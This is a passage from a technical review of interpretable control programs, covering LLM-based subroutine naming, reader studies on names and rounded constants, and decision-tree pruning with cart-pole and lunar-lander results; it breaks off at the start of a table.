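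To check a name, a second language model receives only that name and the types of the input and output, and writes a routine based on them. NomNom substitutes this routine for the original and reruns the program on the user's examples. If the results are right, it accepts the name. Otherwise it requests a new one, up to 20 times. For g2, the first model proposed "findLargestElement", and the second wrote a routine that passed. For another routine, which returns the n-th smallest element, the first model proposed "genNextGreaterValue", and the rebuilt version failed. NomNom names the lowest-level subroutines first, so that their names can help in naming the routines that call them.

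The test bank contained 344 subroutines from 144 programs. Nazari and colleagues wrote a reference name for each subroutine and counted a proposed name as correct if its spelling was similar enough to the reference. The figures below are medians of five runs. The second column is a share of the names proposed, and the other columns are shares of the 344 subroutines. The last column is the difference between the first and third.

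| Method | Received a name | Names that were correct | Received a correct name | Received a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 82% | 24% | 20% | 62% |
| With recorded examples | 97% | 60% | 58% | 39% |
| With the rebuilding check | 42% | 82% | 34% | 8% |
| With repeated attempts | 72% | 79% | 57% | 15% |
| Full NomNom | 76% | 79% | 59% | 17% |

The headline improvement is from 24% to 79%, but almost all of the additional correct names come from the recorded examples. The check and the retries barely change the number of correct names. They cut the share of subroutines with a wrong name from 39% to 17%, but leave about a quarter of the subroutines unnamed. This helps readers if a wrong name does them more harm than a missing one.

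The check makes both kinds of error. In one run it rejected 82 of 198 correct names and accepted 25 of 146 incorrect ones. Some of these "incorrect" names were probably fine, because the spelling comparison is crude. It marked "countElementsMatchingValue" as wrong where the reference was "countOccurrencesOfK". Passing the check also proves little about inputs the examples don't cover. The second model's routine for "findLargestElement", for instance, starts from zero, so it gives the wrong answer for a list of negative numbers.

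The same idea would need some changes for control programs. A tool could easily record a subroutine's inputs and outputs during real runs, but no sensible name would let a model recover the weights 0.9731 and 0.4128. The check would have to test whether the program still earns about the same return with the rebuilt routine. A name like "pole_angle" for the weighted sum would then probably fail, since a routine that ignores the turning speed balances the pole badly. Several slightly different names would pass, because many weightings keep a pole upright. Bashir and colleagues' LINT score works on a similar principle, but it involves rebuilding a whole program from a description.

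### What NomNom's readers compared

Nazari and colleagues then recruited 36 engineering students who knew Python and randomly divided them into two groups of 18. The first group tried to explain four of the synthesized programs. Each student saw two programs with names that GPT-3.5 had chosen from the code alone and two with names from NomNom. The students said what each subroutine did and then talked through a run of the program on a particular input. Graders scored each answer between 0 and 1. Average comprehension was 18% with GPT-3.5's names and 76% with NomNom's.

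This is a very large difference for a reading experiment, and much of it may come from how bad the code-only names were. Nazari and colleagues themselves judged these names nonsensical for four of the 12 subroutines in the four programs and misleading for the other eight. NomNom's names were all appropriate, a better result than on the full test bank. No students saw neutral labels such as g1 and g2, so the study can't separate the benefit of good names from the harm of bad ones.

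Bad names can make code much harder to understand. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment by Avidan and Feitelson in which some variable names were so misleading that consecutive letters of the alphabet would have been better, though apparently nobody had meant them to mislead. Hansen and colleagues' readers were similarly misled when functions called "add_1" and "twice" did nothing. In the NomNom study, some students noticed that a name didn't fit the code and trusted it anyway. Others ignored the name and tried to work out the function themselves, but almost always failed.

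Another problem with the questions is that a student asked what "findLargestElement" does can answer from the name without reading the body. Good names also helped with the harder task of talking through a run, but some students admitted to guessing from the names how the routines fitted together. Students given good names still needed effort to confirm what they thought, and complained that the programs did simple things in complicated ways.

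The second group of 18 rated the names on a scale from 0 (inappropriate) to 1 (appropriate). The code-only names averaged 0.11 and NomNom's averaged 0.89. These students could see the recorded inputs and outputs, and most just checked whether the name fitted them. The ratings are therefore good evidence that the names were accurate, but weak evidence of how well anyone understood the programs.

### Separating the name from the extraction

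Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021), in *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, ran the comparison that the NomNom study lacks, though with short mathematical functions written by people. Each of six functions came in three versions. For the variance of a list, the first version was a single expression. The second changed this only by storing the length and the average in variables called "tmp1" and "tmp2", and the third only renamed those variables to "n" and "mean".

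Each of the 113 participants saw one randomly chosen version of each function. The functions themselves were always called "foo", and participants had to suggest better names for them. More than half of the participants had at least three years of programming work experience.

| What the function does | Correct with one expression | Correct with meaningful names | Change in time to a correct answer |
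|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for a right-angled triangle | 31.0% | 72.8% | −44 s |
| Tests whether two lines are parallel | 61.1% | 73.8% | −27 s |
| Adds up an arithmetic series | 52.8% | 57.2% | −7 s |
| Computes a variance | 64.7% | 67.7% | −17 s |
| Tests for a prime number | 85.7% | 86.8% | −6 s |
| Sorts a list | 94.7% | 93.9% | +10 s |

Only the triangle function showed a statistically significant gain in correct answers on its own. The gain across all six functions together was also significant (p = 0.002), but most of it came from the triangle function. The benefit was largest where the single expression was hardest to understand. For sorting, which nearly everyone recognized, the new variables were if anything a nuisance. One of them, "isGreater", held the result of a comparison that was used on the next line, and Cates and colleagues concede that most programmers wouldn't have written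 it.

Extracting intermediate variables without giving them good names did not reliably help readers. "tmp" variables helped in the triangle function, but for parallel lines and the arithmetic series, readers gave fewer correct answers with them than with the single expression. Cates and colleagues conclude that the names matter more than the splitting. The study used six functions, so this is a reasonable interpretation but not a firm result. It suggests that a tool that extracts subroutines and gives them names like fn_42 may not make programs easier to read.

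Learned logic programs provide another test. A logic program consists of rules such as "X is a grandfather of Y if X is the father of Z and Z is the father of Y", and each relation in it is called a predicate. Some learning systems invent predicates to shorten the program. A definition of great-grandparent that uses only "father" and "mother" needs eight rules, one for each combination over three generations. If the system invents a predicate p1 that means "father or mother", the definition needs only three rules, including the two that define p1.

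*How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* (Schmid, Zeller and colleagues) tested 78 cognitive science students on four such programs, for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each student saw two of the programs with the invented predicate and two without it. Some students saw a family tree with the basic relations labeled "father" and "mother", while others saw the same structure with the labels q1 and q2. Everyone answered seven questions about each program, such as whether the relation held between two given people.

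Students given meaningful names scored higher on all four programs, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, where they answered an estimated 1.55 more of the seven questions correctly. The invented predicate didn't help in general. It may have helped with great-grandparent, the program it shortened most, but only among students who had the anonymous labels and hadn't yet had to name the program (an estimated 1.59 more correct answers, p = 0.09).

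This is weaker evidence against named intermediates than it seems, because the invented predicate never had a meaningful name. Every group saw it as p1 rather than "parent", even the students who saw "father" and "mother", so the experiment tests the effect of extracting a predicate under an anonymous label, much like the "tmp" variables.

Students who could name a program correctly also answered more questions about it correctly. For ancestor, the hardest program, they averaged 5.75 out of 7, against 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. This could be because students who understood the program did well at both tasks. Telling students to think of a name before the questions had no general benefit, which fits this explanation. Experienced readers may need less help. In a pilot with 16 computer science students with a strong background in logic, 13 answered everything correctly, and some of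 them made up names and wrote them on the question sheets without being asked.

Family relations are far simpler than most control programs. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) explains that researchers resorted to such examples because rule learners typically produce flat lists of rules that connect the input directly to the output, and no system at the time could learn richly structured theories for realistic problems.

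### When a name adds a lookup

The strongest evidence against named intermediates comes from Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote sets of rules that supposedly described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. Some rules relied on a condition that recurred in the set, and this condition appeared either written out each time or under a name with its own definition. An example in Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, an earlier version of the study, defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing". With that definition, the two forms might look like this:

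```
Written out:
(checking the news or coughing) and weekend → spices or grains

Named:
checking the news or coughing → windy
windy and weekend → spices or grains
```

Each set of rules contained one, three or five such concepts. Participants predicted a suitable recommendation, checked a given one, or decided whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter the outcome. They needed every concept to answer correctly, so they couldn't skip any definitions. Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people online for each version of the experiment. After excluding those who failed the practice questions or took extremely long over a question, they analysed 62 in the recipe version and 55 in the medical version.

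They expected names to save time. Instead, correct answers took about 13 seconds longer with named concepts in the medical version and 8 seconds longer in the recipe version, both statistically significant differences. Accuracy was slightly higher with names in both versions, but not significantly so. The instructions put accuracy ahead of speed, so most people probably took whatever time they needed to get the answer right. Each further concept, named or not, added about 6 seconds, while an extra line of rules added about 1 second and an extra term in a rule's output about 2. Repeating conditions in more of the rules had no significant effect.

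Lage and colleagues suggest that named concepts made the rules harder to scan, and that readers may have been slower because they needed two lines instead of one. When the rules are written out in full, a reader who knows the alien is coughing can look for "coughing" and find the relevant rule. With named concepts, that search leads to the definition of "windy", and the reader has to remember that word and search again.

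The design also gave names little chance to help. "Windy" is an arbitrary word for coughing or checking the news, so it can't remind anyone of its definition, and the condition it replaces is only a few words long. Each question also concerned a different alien with its own rules, so readers had to learn the names and then discard them, whereas someone who maintains a controller for months learns its names once. The experiment shows only that a new and uninformative name slows people down when they work through a single decision.

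Even well-named code can slow readers down. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 beginners as they worked out the output of short programs. In each of eight tasks, the key calculation appeared either in the main code or in a separate, sensibly named method. The separate method cut the time spent on the relevant lines by 70% to 79% in two tasks and increased it by 108% to 167% in three others. It helped with more involved logic, such as computing a factorial or finding the highest grade, but hurt when the method only multiplied the side of a square by itself. In that task, participants looked back and forth between the call and the method, although the name already made the calculation clear. More experienced readers might trust the name and move on. In a separate survey of 58 beginners, many said they preferred the extracted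 versions, another case in which preferences did not match performance.

These results are fairly consistent. A name saves work when it is accurate, the reader already knows what it means, and the code behind it is hard to understand, because the reader can skip that code. DreamCoder's way of finding the largest number is a good candidate for naming. If the code is as easy to read as the name, or the name means nothing to the reader, the name only gives the reader one more thing to look up.

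In a control program, whether a name helps also depends on the reader's task. To predict the cart-pole program's action, a reader has to compute the weighted sum, so the name "angle_soon" saves no arithmetic and adds the step of looking up the formula a line above. The name is more useful to someone who wants to know what the program is trying to do, since they can get most of the answer from it. A designer can keep the lookup quick by putting the definition directly above the test that uses it.

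A reader study should include both tasks and a version with neutral labels. It also needs questions that readers can't answer by repeating a variable's name, such as why the program sometimes pushes left while the pole is still leaning right. Readers who understand the weighted sum will say that the pole is already turning back fast enough to end up on the left.

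## How coarsely can constants be rounded?

A good name helps readers understand what the weighted sum in the cart-pole program is for, but they still have to multiply by 0.9731 and 0.4128 to predict an action. Rounding these constants makes the arithmetic easier. Unlike deleting dead code or adding a name, it also changes some of the program's actions, so it can reduce return.

### Rounding the cart-pole test

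Multiplying or dividing both sides of a test by the same positive number changes no action, so only the ratios between the constants matter. Rounding without regard to this can go badly wrong. If someone rounds the original weights straight to whole numbers, 0.9731 becomes 1 and 0.4128 becomes 0, and the program no longer takes account of how fast the pole is turning. Dividing by 0.4128 first avoids this. To three decimal places, the test becomes:

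```
2.357*pole_angle + turning_speed <= 0.004
```

Rounding these constants to whole numbers gives:

```
2*pole_angle + turning_speed <= 0
```

In the earlier example, the pole leans right by 0.02 radians and swings back at 0.06 radians per second. The arithmetic now simplifies to 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02, so the program pushes left. Half the new sum is the pole's projected angle half a second ahead, instead of 0.42 seconds ahead.

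At any given angle, the two rules disagree only at speeds between the points where each switches action. At an angle of 0.1, the original switches at about −0.232 and the rounded rule at −0.2, so between those speeds the original pushes right and the rounded rule pushes left. The width of this range is about |0.357*angle − 0.004|, which is close to zero when the pole is nearly upright and grows as the pole leans further.

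Other whole-number weights come closer to the original ratio:

| Push left if this is at most 0 | Switches at (angle 0.1) | Width of the band of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2*angle + speed | −0.200 | 0.032 |
| 3*angle + speed | −0.300 | 0.068 |
| 5*angle + 2*speed | −0.250 | 0.018 |
| 7*angle + 3*speed | −0.233 | 0.002 |
| angle | never | every speed below −0.232 |

The weights 7 and 3 almost reproduce the original, but the reader again has to do two multiplications. *CDT* (2020), a paper on decision trees for control, quotes the rule in the second row as a known solution to cart-pole. That rule is further from the invented balancer than 2*angle + speed is, so the task probably tolerates a fairly wide range of ratios.

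### Why a small change can matter

Even a band 0.032 wide can matter. In the standard simulator, one push changes the pole's turning speed by about 0.29 radians per second, so pushing left instead of right makes a difference of nearly 0.6 at the next step, almost 20 times the width of the band. From then on, the two programs receive different states. The rounded program may correct the difference within a few steps, but the pole may fall first if it was already close to falling.

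An error in a threshold can also push in the same direction at every step. Suppose, for simplicity, that the left and right pushes average out to a smooth force. The original program would then hold the pole at a lean of 0.00175 radians to the right, where the weighted sum equals 0.0017. To keep the pole from falling, the cart would have to accelerate steadily to the right at about 0.017 metres per second squared. Over a 10-second run it would travel about 0.86 metres, and the run ends if it gets 2.4 metres from the centre. Rounding the threshold to 0 removes this drift. In another program, where the search had chosen the threshold to cancel some other bias, the same rounding would introduce a drift.

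Some rounding has no effect on a run. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) uses this fact to speed up a search for decision trees. In its example, a tree tests whether a variable is at least 1, and the smallest value that passes the test during the run is 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 can't change the run, because every value still passes or fails as before. Raising it to 3 makes 2.3 fail, which might change the run, so the search has to try it.

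A designer could use the same reasoning to round the constants in a finished program. For each test, the designer records the closest values on either side of the threshold and picks the roundest number between them. This guarantees identical runs only from the recorded starting states, and only if the simulator has no randomness. The gaps shrink as more runs are recorded, but with whole-number inputs they are always at least 1 wide. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management* (Genetti, Longobardi and Iacca, 2025) includes a tree that sends an order to an outside supplier if it needs more than 4 units of component A. If the search had instead produced a threshold of 4.37, it could be rounded to 4 without changing any decisions.

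### Rounding after training

The simplest method is to round every constant to the nearest allowed value after the search. Its weaknesses are best known from scoring systems, which doctors use to estimate risks by adding up whole-number points for a few facts about a patient. *FasterRisk* (2022) notes that rounding is fast but can produce much worse scoring systems than choosing the whole numbers by optimization.

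Rounding each constant to its nearest value may be a poor choice for all of them together. If a model has d weights and a threshold, and each can be rounded up or down, there are 2^(d+1) ways to round it. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes sequential rounding, which fixes one constant at a time. At each step it tries rounding each remaining constant up and down, and keeps the change that leaves the model's error lowest. A second procedure then improves the result by changing one integer at a time, and can move a constant beyond the integers on either side of its original value. *FasterRisk* identifies sequential rounding's inability to do this as its drawback.

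With re-tuning, the designer rounds one constant, freezes it, adjusts the others to maximize return, and then rounds the next. The constants that are still free can compensate for the ones already rounded, but none remain to compensate for the last. This compensation is limited in the cart-pole program, because dividing by 0.4128 leaves only a ratio and a threshold to tune.

Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) show in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* how much re-tuning can repair a program, although they cut rules rather than rounding constants. They kept only the top four rules of a 26-rule tree for a lunar-landing task, and these completed 51% of the landings with an average return of 43. After they re-tuned the weights, the same four rules completed 96%, with an average return of 231. Part of the gain came from changing the goal, because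 they had first fitted the weights to imitate a neural network and then re-tuned them for return. Re-tuning the uncut tree in the same way also raised its return from 169 to 215.

Methods for building scoring systems minimize errors on a fixed set of data, but the number of errors is a poor guide to a control program's return, as in Qian and colleagues' lunar-landing test. In cart-pole, Dhebar and colleagues fitted trees to different amounts of data from a network. Trees that matched the network in 83% of test states completed 95% of their runs, while trees that matched it in 80% completed 51%. So someone who rounds a controller one constant at a time should judge each change by running the program, even though that takes longer than counting errors.

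### Optimizing over small integers

Instead of rounding long constants, one can allow only short ones from the start. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems*, do this for scoring systems with a method called SLIM. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) writes the problem as

`minimize Loss(λ) + C0·‖λ‖₀ + ε·‖λ‖₁, with λ in L`

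where λ is the list of coefficients and L is the set of allowed values, such as the whole numbers from −5 to 5. The loss is the share of cases the model classifies wrongly. ‖λ‖₀ is the number of coefficients that aren't zero, so C0 sets how much accuracy an extra variable has to bring to be worth including. ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' sizes. With a very small ε, it serves mainly to break ties: "2*angle + speed ≤ 0" and "4*angle + 2*speed ≤ 0" are the same rule, and the last term selects the one with smaller numbers.

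An integer-programming solver can find the best solution, but *FasterRisk* says this tends to be slow and impractical for larger problems. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015), by contrast, reports that current solvers can train such models for many real problems.

For a controller, the search would maximize return instead of minimizing loss, and a small program hardly needs a solver. If both weights in the cart-pole test are whole numbers from −5 to 5 and the threshold is 0, there are 80 different rules after merging duplicates such as (2, 1) and (4, 2). A computer could run each rule 100 times and keep the best, or the simplest of those within the tolerance. The same range gives about 14,600 combinations of weights for four variables and 214 million for eight, so larger programs need a more efficient search.

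### Searching over a grid

A grid lets the designer choose a different step for each variable. Some languages go further and restrict constants to a fixed list of numbers, as the MicroRTS language does.

Demirović and colleagues search every tree up to a given size whose thresholds lie on a grid, and return the one that performs best from the chosen starting states in a simulator without randomness. There are on the order of |P|^n · |A|^(n+1) trees with n tests, where |P| is the number of possible tests and |A| the number of actions. For a tree with seven tests, going from 5 thresholds per variable to 20 multiplies the number of trees by 4^7, or 16,384. The search time increased much less, because the search skips thresholds that can't change a run. On mountain car, where a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill, the time rose from about 6 seconds to 446.

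A coarse grid is thus quicker to search and easier to read, but it may leave out the good programs. In cart-pole, the search averaged 1,420 seconds with 10 thresholds per variable and only 10 seconds with 15, because the finer grid contained a tree that balanced the pole for all 10,000 steps and the search could stop once it found that tree.

*Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees* (Custode and Iacca, 2020) combines an evolutionary search with a grid of allowed thresholds. Each candidate is a list of integers that a grammar turns into a tree. At each choice in the grammar, the algorithm divides the next integer by the number of options and uses the remainder to pick one. For cart-pole, the thresholds for the pole's angle start at −0.418 and rise in steps of 0.01, which gives 84 options. Dividing the integer 1,052 by 84 leaves a remainder of 44, so the threshold is −0.418 +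 44 × 0.01 = 0.022.

The list fixes the tests but not the actions. Each leaf keeps an estimate of how good each action is, and the tree learns these estimates while it plays. After taking action a in leaf i, receiving reward r and arriving in leaf j, it updates the estimate by Q-learning:

`Q_i(a) ← (1 − α)·Q_i(a) + α·(r + γ·max Q_j)`

Here α sets how fast the estimate changes, γ is the discount factor, and max Q_j is the estimate for the best action in the new leaf. The tree usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries a random one. It replaces its parent only if its average score over 10 runs is higher than its parent's. Custode and Iacca evolve 200 trees for 100 generations, then delete the parts of the final tree that go unused in 100 runs and merge leaves with the same action.

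One of the best trees for cart-pole reads:

```
if turning_speed < 0.074 and pole_angle < 0.022:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

These thresholds lie on a coarse grid, but they aren't round numbers. The angle grid starts at −0.418 and the turning-speed grid at −0.836, so neither contains 0, 0.02 or 0.07. A grid starting from 0 would have been just as coarse and easier to read. For mountain car, the steps of 0.05 for position and 0.005 for velocity happen to fall on round numbers, and the best tree uses thresholds such as −0.9, −0.3 and 0.

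Searches with restricted constants can still find trees that earn a high return. With one variable per test, all 10 cart-pole searches produced a tree that passed the usual mark of 475 out of 500, and Custode gives the average as 497 in a later thesis. In mountain car, 7 of 10 passed, and the best tree averaged −101.7, ahead of the −104.6 scored by the best neural network on a public leaderboard. In a lunar-landing task where the grammar fixed every threshold at 0 and the search chose only the weights, all 10 passed. Custode and Iacca compare their trees with other methods but not with the same search using unrestricted constants, so the results don't show how much the restriction lowered the return.

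The limit on run length can also hide a loss in performance. Four of the cart-pole trees scored a perfect 500, but when Custode and Iacca let runs continue for up to 10,000 steps, their averages ranged from about 2,600 to 5,800. A program could therefore reach the 500-step limit both before and after rounding even if rounding made it worse, so the comparison is worth repeating with longer runs.

### How much error a program tolerates

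Custode and Iacca also added random noise to the state given to their best trees. This gives a rough idea of how far thresholds can be rounded, because adding 0.01 to a reading has the same effect on a test as lowering its threshold by 0.01. In cart-pole, the tree with one variable per test tolerated noise with a standard deviation of about twice the grid's step of 0.01. In mountain car, the corresponding tree failed even with noise smaller than the finest step, 0.005. The car's velocity only ranges from −0.07 to 0.07, so an error that would hardly matter for a pole's angle is large for the car's velocity.

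The number of decimal places is a poor guide to how coarsely a constant can be rounded. It makes more sense to choose a rounding increment in proportion to the range of values each variable takes in real runs. Noise changes at every time step and partly averages out, whereas a rounded threshold is wrong in the same direction throughout the run. Tolerance to noise can therefore only suggest which rounding to try.

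### Rounding for chips is a different problem

Engineers also round constants to fit a controller on cheap hardware, which is usually called quantization, but the best constants for a chip can be harder to read. If an 8-bit format stores numbers between −1 and 1 in steps of 1/128, the weight 0.4128 becomes 53/128, or 0.4140625, which uses less memory but takes longer to write. The constant 0.1 is easy to read but has no exact binary form. Low-precision hardware may also round the result of every multiplication and addition, while rounding for readers changes only the constants in the text. A controller that works well in 8-bit arithmetic may therefore fail with one-digit weights, and the reverse is also possible.

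### Do round constants help readers?

The idea that rounding constants makes control programs more readable is an assumption. Ustun and colleagues take it as a premise that an interpretable scoring system needs whole-number coefficients. Custode and Iacca's formula for the complexity of a tree can't be used to test the idea, because it counts constants but ignores their digits, so 2.357 and 2 get the same score. The reader survey on which the formula is based used only simple constants.

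The nearest evidence comes from news articles. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, randomly assigned people to read three short articles with either precise numbers, such as 41,282, or versions rounded to one leading digit, such as 40,000. The readers then recalled the six numbers and used them to estimate new quantities, such as the percentage of applicants a university had accepted. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the value based on the precise numbers, even for people who had seen only the round ones. Among the 1,047 people analysed, the results were:

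| | Precise numbers | Round numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers recalled correctly | 49% | 68% |
| Estimates correct | 27% | 60% |
| Median time for all recall questions | 70 s | 62 s |
| Median time for all estimates | 47 s | 44 s |

Much of this benefit was to memory, which matters less for a program that stays in front of the reader. Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people's estimates followed from the numbers they recalled, whether or not they had recalled them correctly. People who had read precise numbers were 40 to 55 percentage points less likely to give an estimate consistent with the numbers they recalled. Making such an estimate is closer to working out a program's action, so the result suggests that round constants would reduce mistakes in mental arithmetic. In a separate survey of 72 people, about 80% found two or three leading digits acceptable in a news report, so readers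 may not want constants as short as possible.

Round constants won't rescue a complicated formula. Dhebar and colleagues print a cart-pole controller whose constants all have two digits:

`|−0.18·x0/x2² − 0.63/x3² + 0.67| − 0.24 ≤ 0`

The variables are also rescaled versions of the cart's position and the pole's angle and turning speed, and the rescaling has its own constants. To check one action by hand, a reader has to apply those constants first, then square, divide and take an absolute value, so rounding 0.18 to 0.2 would hardly help.

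If even a small loss of return is unacceptable, a designer can keep the long constants in the program and show readers a rounded copy. If the copy of the cart-pole test uses the weight 2.36 and the threshold 0.004, a reader would predict the wrong push at an angle of 0.1 only for speeds within a band about 0.0004 wide. The weight 2 and the threshold 0 make the arithmetic easier, but at the same angle the reader would predict the wrong push for any speed between −0.232 and −0.2.

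## How far can a finished program be pruned before performance falls?

A tree distilled from a neural network can have a thousand leaves, and rounding its constants doesn't make it shorter. Lossy pruning replaces whole branches with single actions, so the designer has to find branches that can be replaced without losing much return.

### Depth, impurity and visits

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) compares three ways of choosing what to cut. Depth pruning cuts every branch at a fixed number of tests from the top. Each new leaf takes the most common action among the recorded states that reach it. Because depth alone determines what is cut, this method can remove a useful test and keep a useless one higher up.

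Impurity pruning considers how mixed the actions within a branch are, using the Gini formula:

`impurity = 1 − Σ p_k²`

Here p_k is the share of the branch's recorded states whose action is k. If the action is "push left" in half of them and "push right" in the other half, the impurity is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. If they all have the same action, it is 0. The method turns any branch with an impurity below a chosen limit into a leaf. If the action is "push left" in 99 of 100 states, the impurity is 0.0198, so the method would remove the test that picks out the hundredth state under almost any limit.

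Visit-based pruning runs the program, counts the visits to each node, and removes the least-visited nodes first. Custode and Iacca use a cautious version of this, deleting only the parts that go unused in 100 runs.

### Why a rare branch can matter

How often a program uses a branch is only half of what determines the cost of removing it. The average return lost by a cut is

`loss = Σ visits(s) × cost(s)`

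summed over the states s where the action changes. The first factor is how often the pruned program reaches s in an average run. The second is the return lost by taking the new action there once and then going back to the original program.

Suppose a cart-pole program has a branch that catches the pole just before it falls. One run in five needs this branch and would lose 300 points without it, so removing it lowers the average score by 0.2 × 300 = 60 points. Another branch makes small corrections 100 times a run, each worth 0.05 points, so removing it lowers the score by only 100 × 0.05 = 5 points. Pruning the least-visited branch first would remove the one that catches the pole, even though the score depends on it more. Impurity pruning is prone to the same mistake because it also counts states without weighing how much the action taken in each one affects the score.

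In *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020), Pouget, Chockler and colleagues found that a trained cart-pole network's decisions mattered most when the pole was close to falling, though it was usually near the centre. They ran the network many times, each time making it repeat its previous action in some randomly chosen states, and recorded whether the run still reached a target return. They ranked states as important if repeating the action there tended to coincide with missing the target.

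The network then decided only in the top-ranked states and repeated its previous action everywhere else. In cart-pole, it recovered 90% of its original return when it decided in 31% of the states, compared with 65% of the states under a random ranking. Ranking states by how often they were visited also did well on the share of states, but it did much worse on the share of decisions the network made during a run, because the most visited states account for most of those decisions. The test used neural networks and coarse groups of similar states, so it shows which decisions matter but doesn't produce a readable program.

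### Checking every cut

Ringer and Tokic deal with this risk by running the program again after each cut. They used INTERPRETER's method to distill ten trained networks, for standard control tasks and simulated robots, into trees of up to 1,024 leaves each. The cart-pole tree grew far larger than the task requires, while trees for mountain car never exceeded 340 leaves. Before pruning, most trees performed roughly as well as their networks, but those for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, achieved only 56% and 46% of their networks' returns.

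Their visit-based method removes nodes in batches. The batch size is the square root of the tree's size, rounded down to a power of two, which gives 32 for a tree with 1,024 leaves. If the return falls too far, the method splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, continuing down to single nodes if necessary. If just one node in a batch of 32 is essential, splitting finds it in 11 tests instead of 32. After a successful cut, the method merges identical leaves and counts the visits again. It keeps a list of the nodes it couldn't remove and retries them when it can't remove anything else, since later cuts may have made them unnecessary.

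The lowest return that it accepts at step i is

`R_min,i = min(max(R_(i−1) − Δ, Φ), Γ)`

where R_(i−1) is the return after the previous accepted cut. The other three quantities depend on the original tree's return, R_base, and on two settings, δ and φ:

- Δ = δ·|R_base| is the largest drop allowed in one step.
- Φ = R_base − (1 − φ)·|R_base| is the absolute floor.
- Γ = R_base − Δ is a ceiling on the requirement, so that one lucky result doesn't make the next cut impossible.

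With a base return of 200, δ = 0.05 and φ = 0.8, Δ is 10, Φ is 160 and Γ is 190. If every cut costs as much as the rule allows, the requirement drifts downwards:

| Cut | Return before | Lowest acceptable return | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 190 | 190 |
| 2 | 190 | 180 | 180 |
| 3 | 180 | 170 | 170 |
| 4 | 170 | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

Each step loses at most 5% of the original return, but together the steps lose 20%, so anyone who uses the rule should treat φ as the real tolerance when setting it. If the first pruned tree scored 215, the rule without Γ would require the next one to score at least 205, which is more than the original tree scored.

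The pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses a different rule, the lower of Φ and R_(i−1) − Δ. In the example, this rule would allow a fall from 200 to 160 in the first cut, then to 150, then to 140, with no lower limit. Anyone who reimplements the method should use the formula in the main text.

### What the results support

In most tasks, the return declined as the tree shrank, then dropped sharply once the tree was below a certain size. In Acrobot, where a motor must swing a two-part arm upwards, pruning temporarily raised the return. The cart-pole tree went from eight leaves to six with no loss in performance. Ringer and Tokic report that the visit-based method did best in most tasks.

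The visit-based method's advantage may have little to do with visit counts. It checked the return after every cut and could undo the cut, whereas the other two methods followed a fixed schedule. Ringer and Tokic credit the checks. To test whether visit counts help, one would have to compare the method with random node removal under the same checks.

The most detailed figures are for a lunar lander with continuous engine thrust:

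| Leaves | Average return | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

In Ringer and Tokic's averages, a tree with 32 leaves keeps 87% of the return of one with 1,024, a loss of 30 points. The margin of error is uncertain because they don't report how many runs each average covers. If the spreads they report are standard deviations, the margin is plus or minus 26 points with 100 runs per average. With 10 runs it is plus or minus 82, which is compatible with a large loss or with a gain. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take about 670 runs of each tree.

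The 32-leaf tree also scored highest of the five listed trees with 29 to 33 leaves, so its score probably overstates what a tree of that size typically achieves. The five average 187, which is a fairer estimate. The recovery from the low point still seems real, because all five scored higher than all five listed trees with 116 to 126 leaves, which average 148. The later cuts may have removed branches that were steering the lander badly. The larger spreads at the low point probably reflect a mix of good landings and crashes, so the share of crashes would be useful to report alongside the average.

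Noise also causes errors during the search. Ringer and Tokic describe their rule as a non-inferiority test, but it compares two averages and ignores their uncertainty. In the example with a base return of 200, suppose that single runs have a standard deviation of 100 and that each check averages 100 runs. The average then has a standard error of 10, as large as Δ. A harmless first cut would fail the check 16% of the time, and a cut that lowers the true average return by 15 points would pass 31% of the time. A long search makes many such errors, and retrying rejected nodes gives harmful cuts another chance to pass by luck. The final tree therefore needs to be tested on new runs that weren't used to choose it.

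Ringer and Tokic don't report their values of δ and φ either. Between 32 and 31 leaves, the return falls by 38 points, or 16% of the base. If the 32-leaf and 31-leaf programs came from consecutive accepted cuts, the tolerance for a single step was at least 0.16, much looser than in the example.

Ringer and Tokic measure interpretability by leaf count alone and leave user studies to future work. They concede that a larger tree with clearer tests might be easier to read. Reducing a balanced tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 cuts the comparisons needed to predict one action from ten to five, but 32 leaves are still a lot to keep in mind.

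The method also records every accepted cut and its effect on return, which Ringer and Tokic see as an advantage over training a small tree. An engineer could use this record to find when a particular branch disappeared. But reading hundreds of intermediate trees is hardly easier than reading the final one.

### Re-tuning what is left

A pruned tree keeps constants that the search chose when the missing branches were still there. Dhebar and colleagues re-tuned them after pruning, which is how their four-rule lunar lander came to complete 96% of its landings. They made the same test at other sizes, each time keeping only the top layers of a 26-rule tree:

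| Rules kept | Return after pruning | Return after re-tuning | Landings after pruning | Landings after re-tuning |
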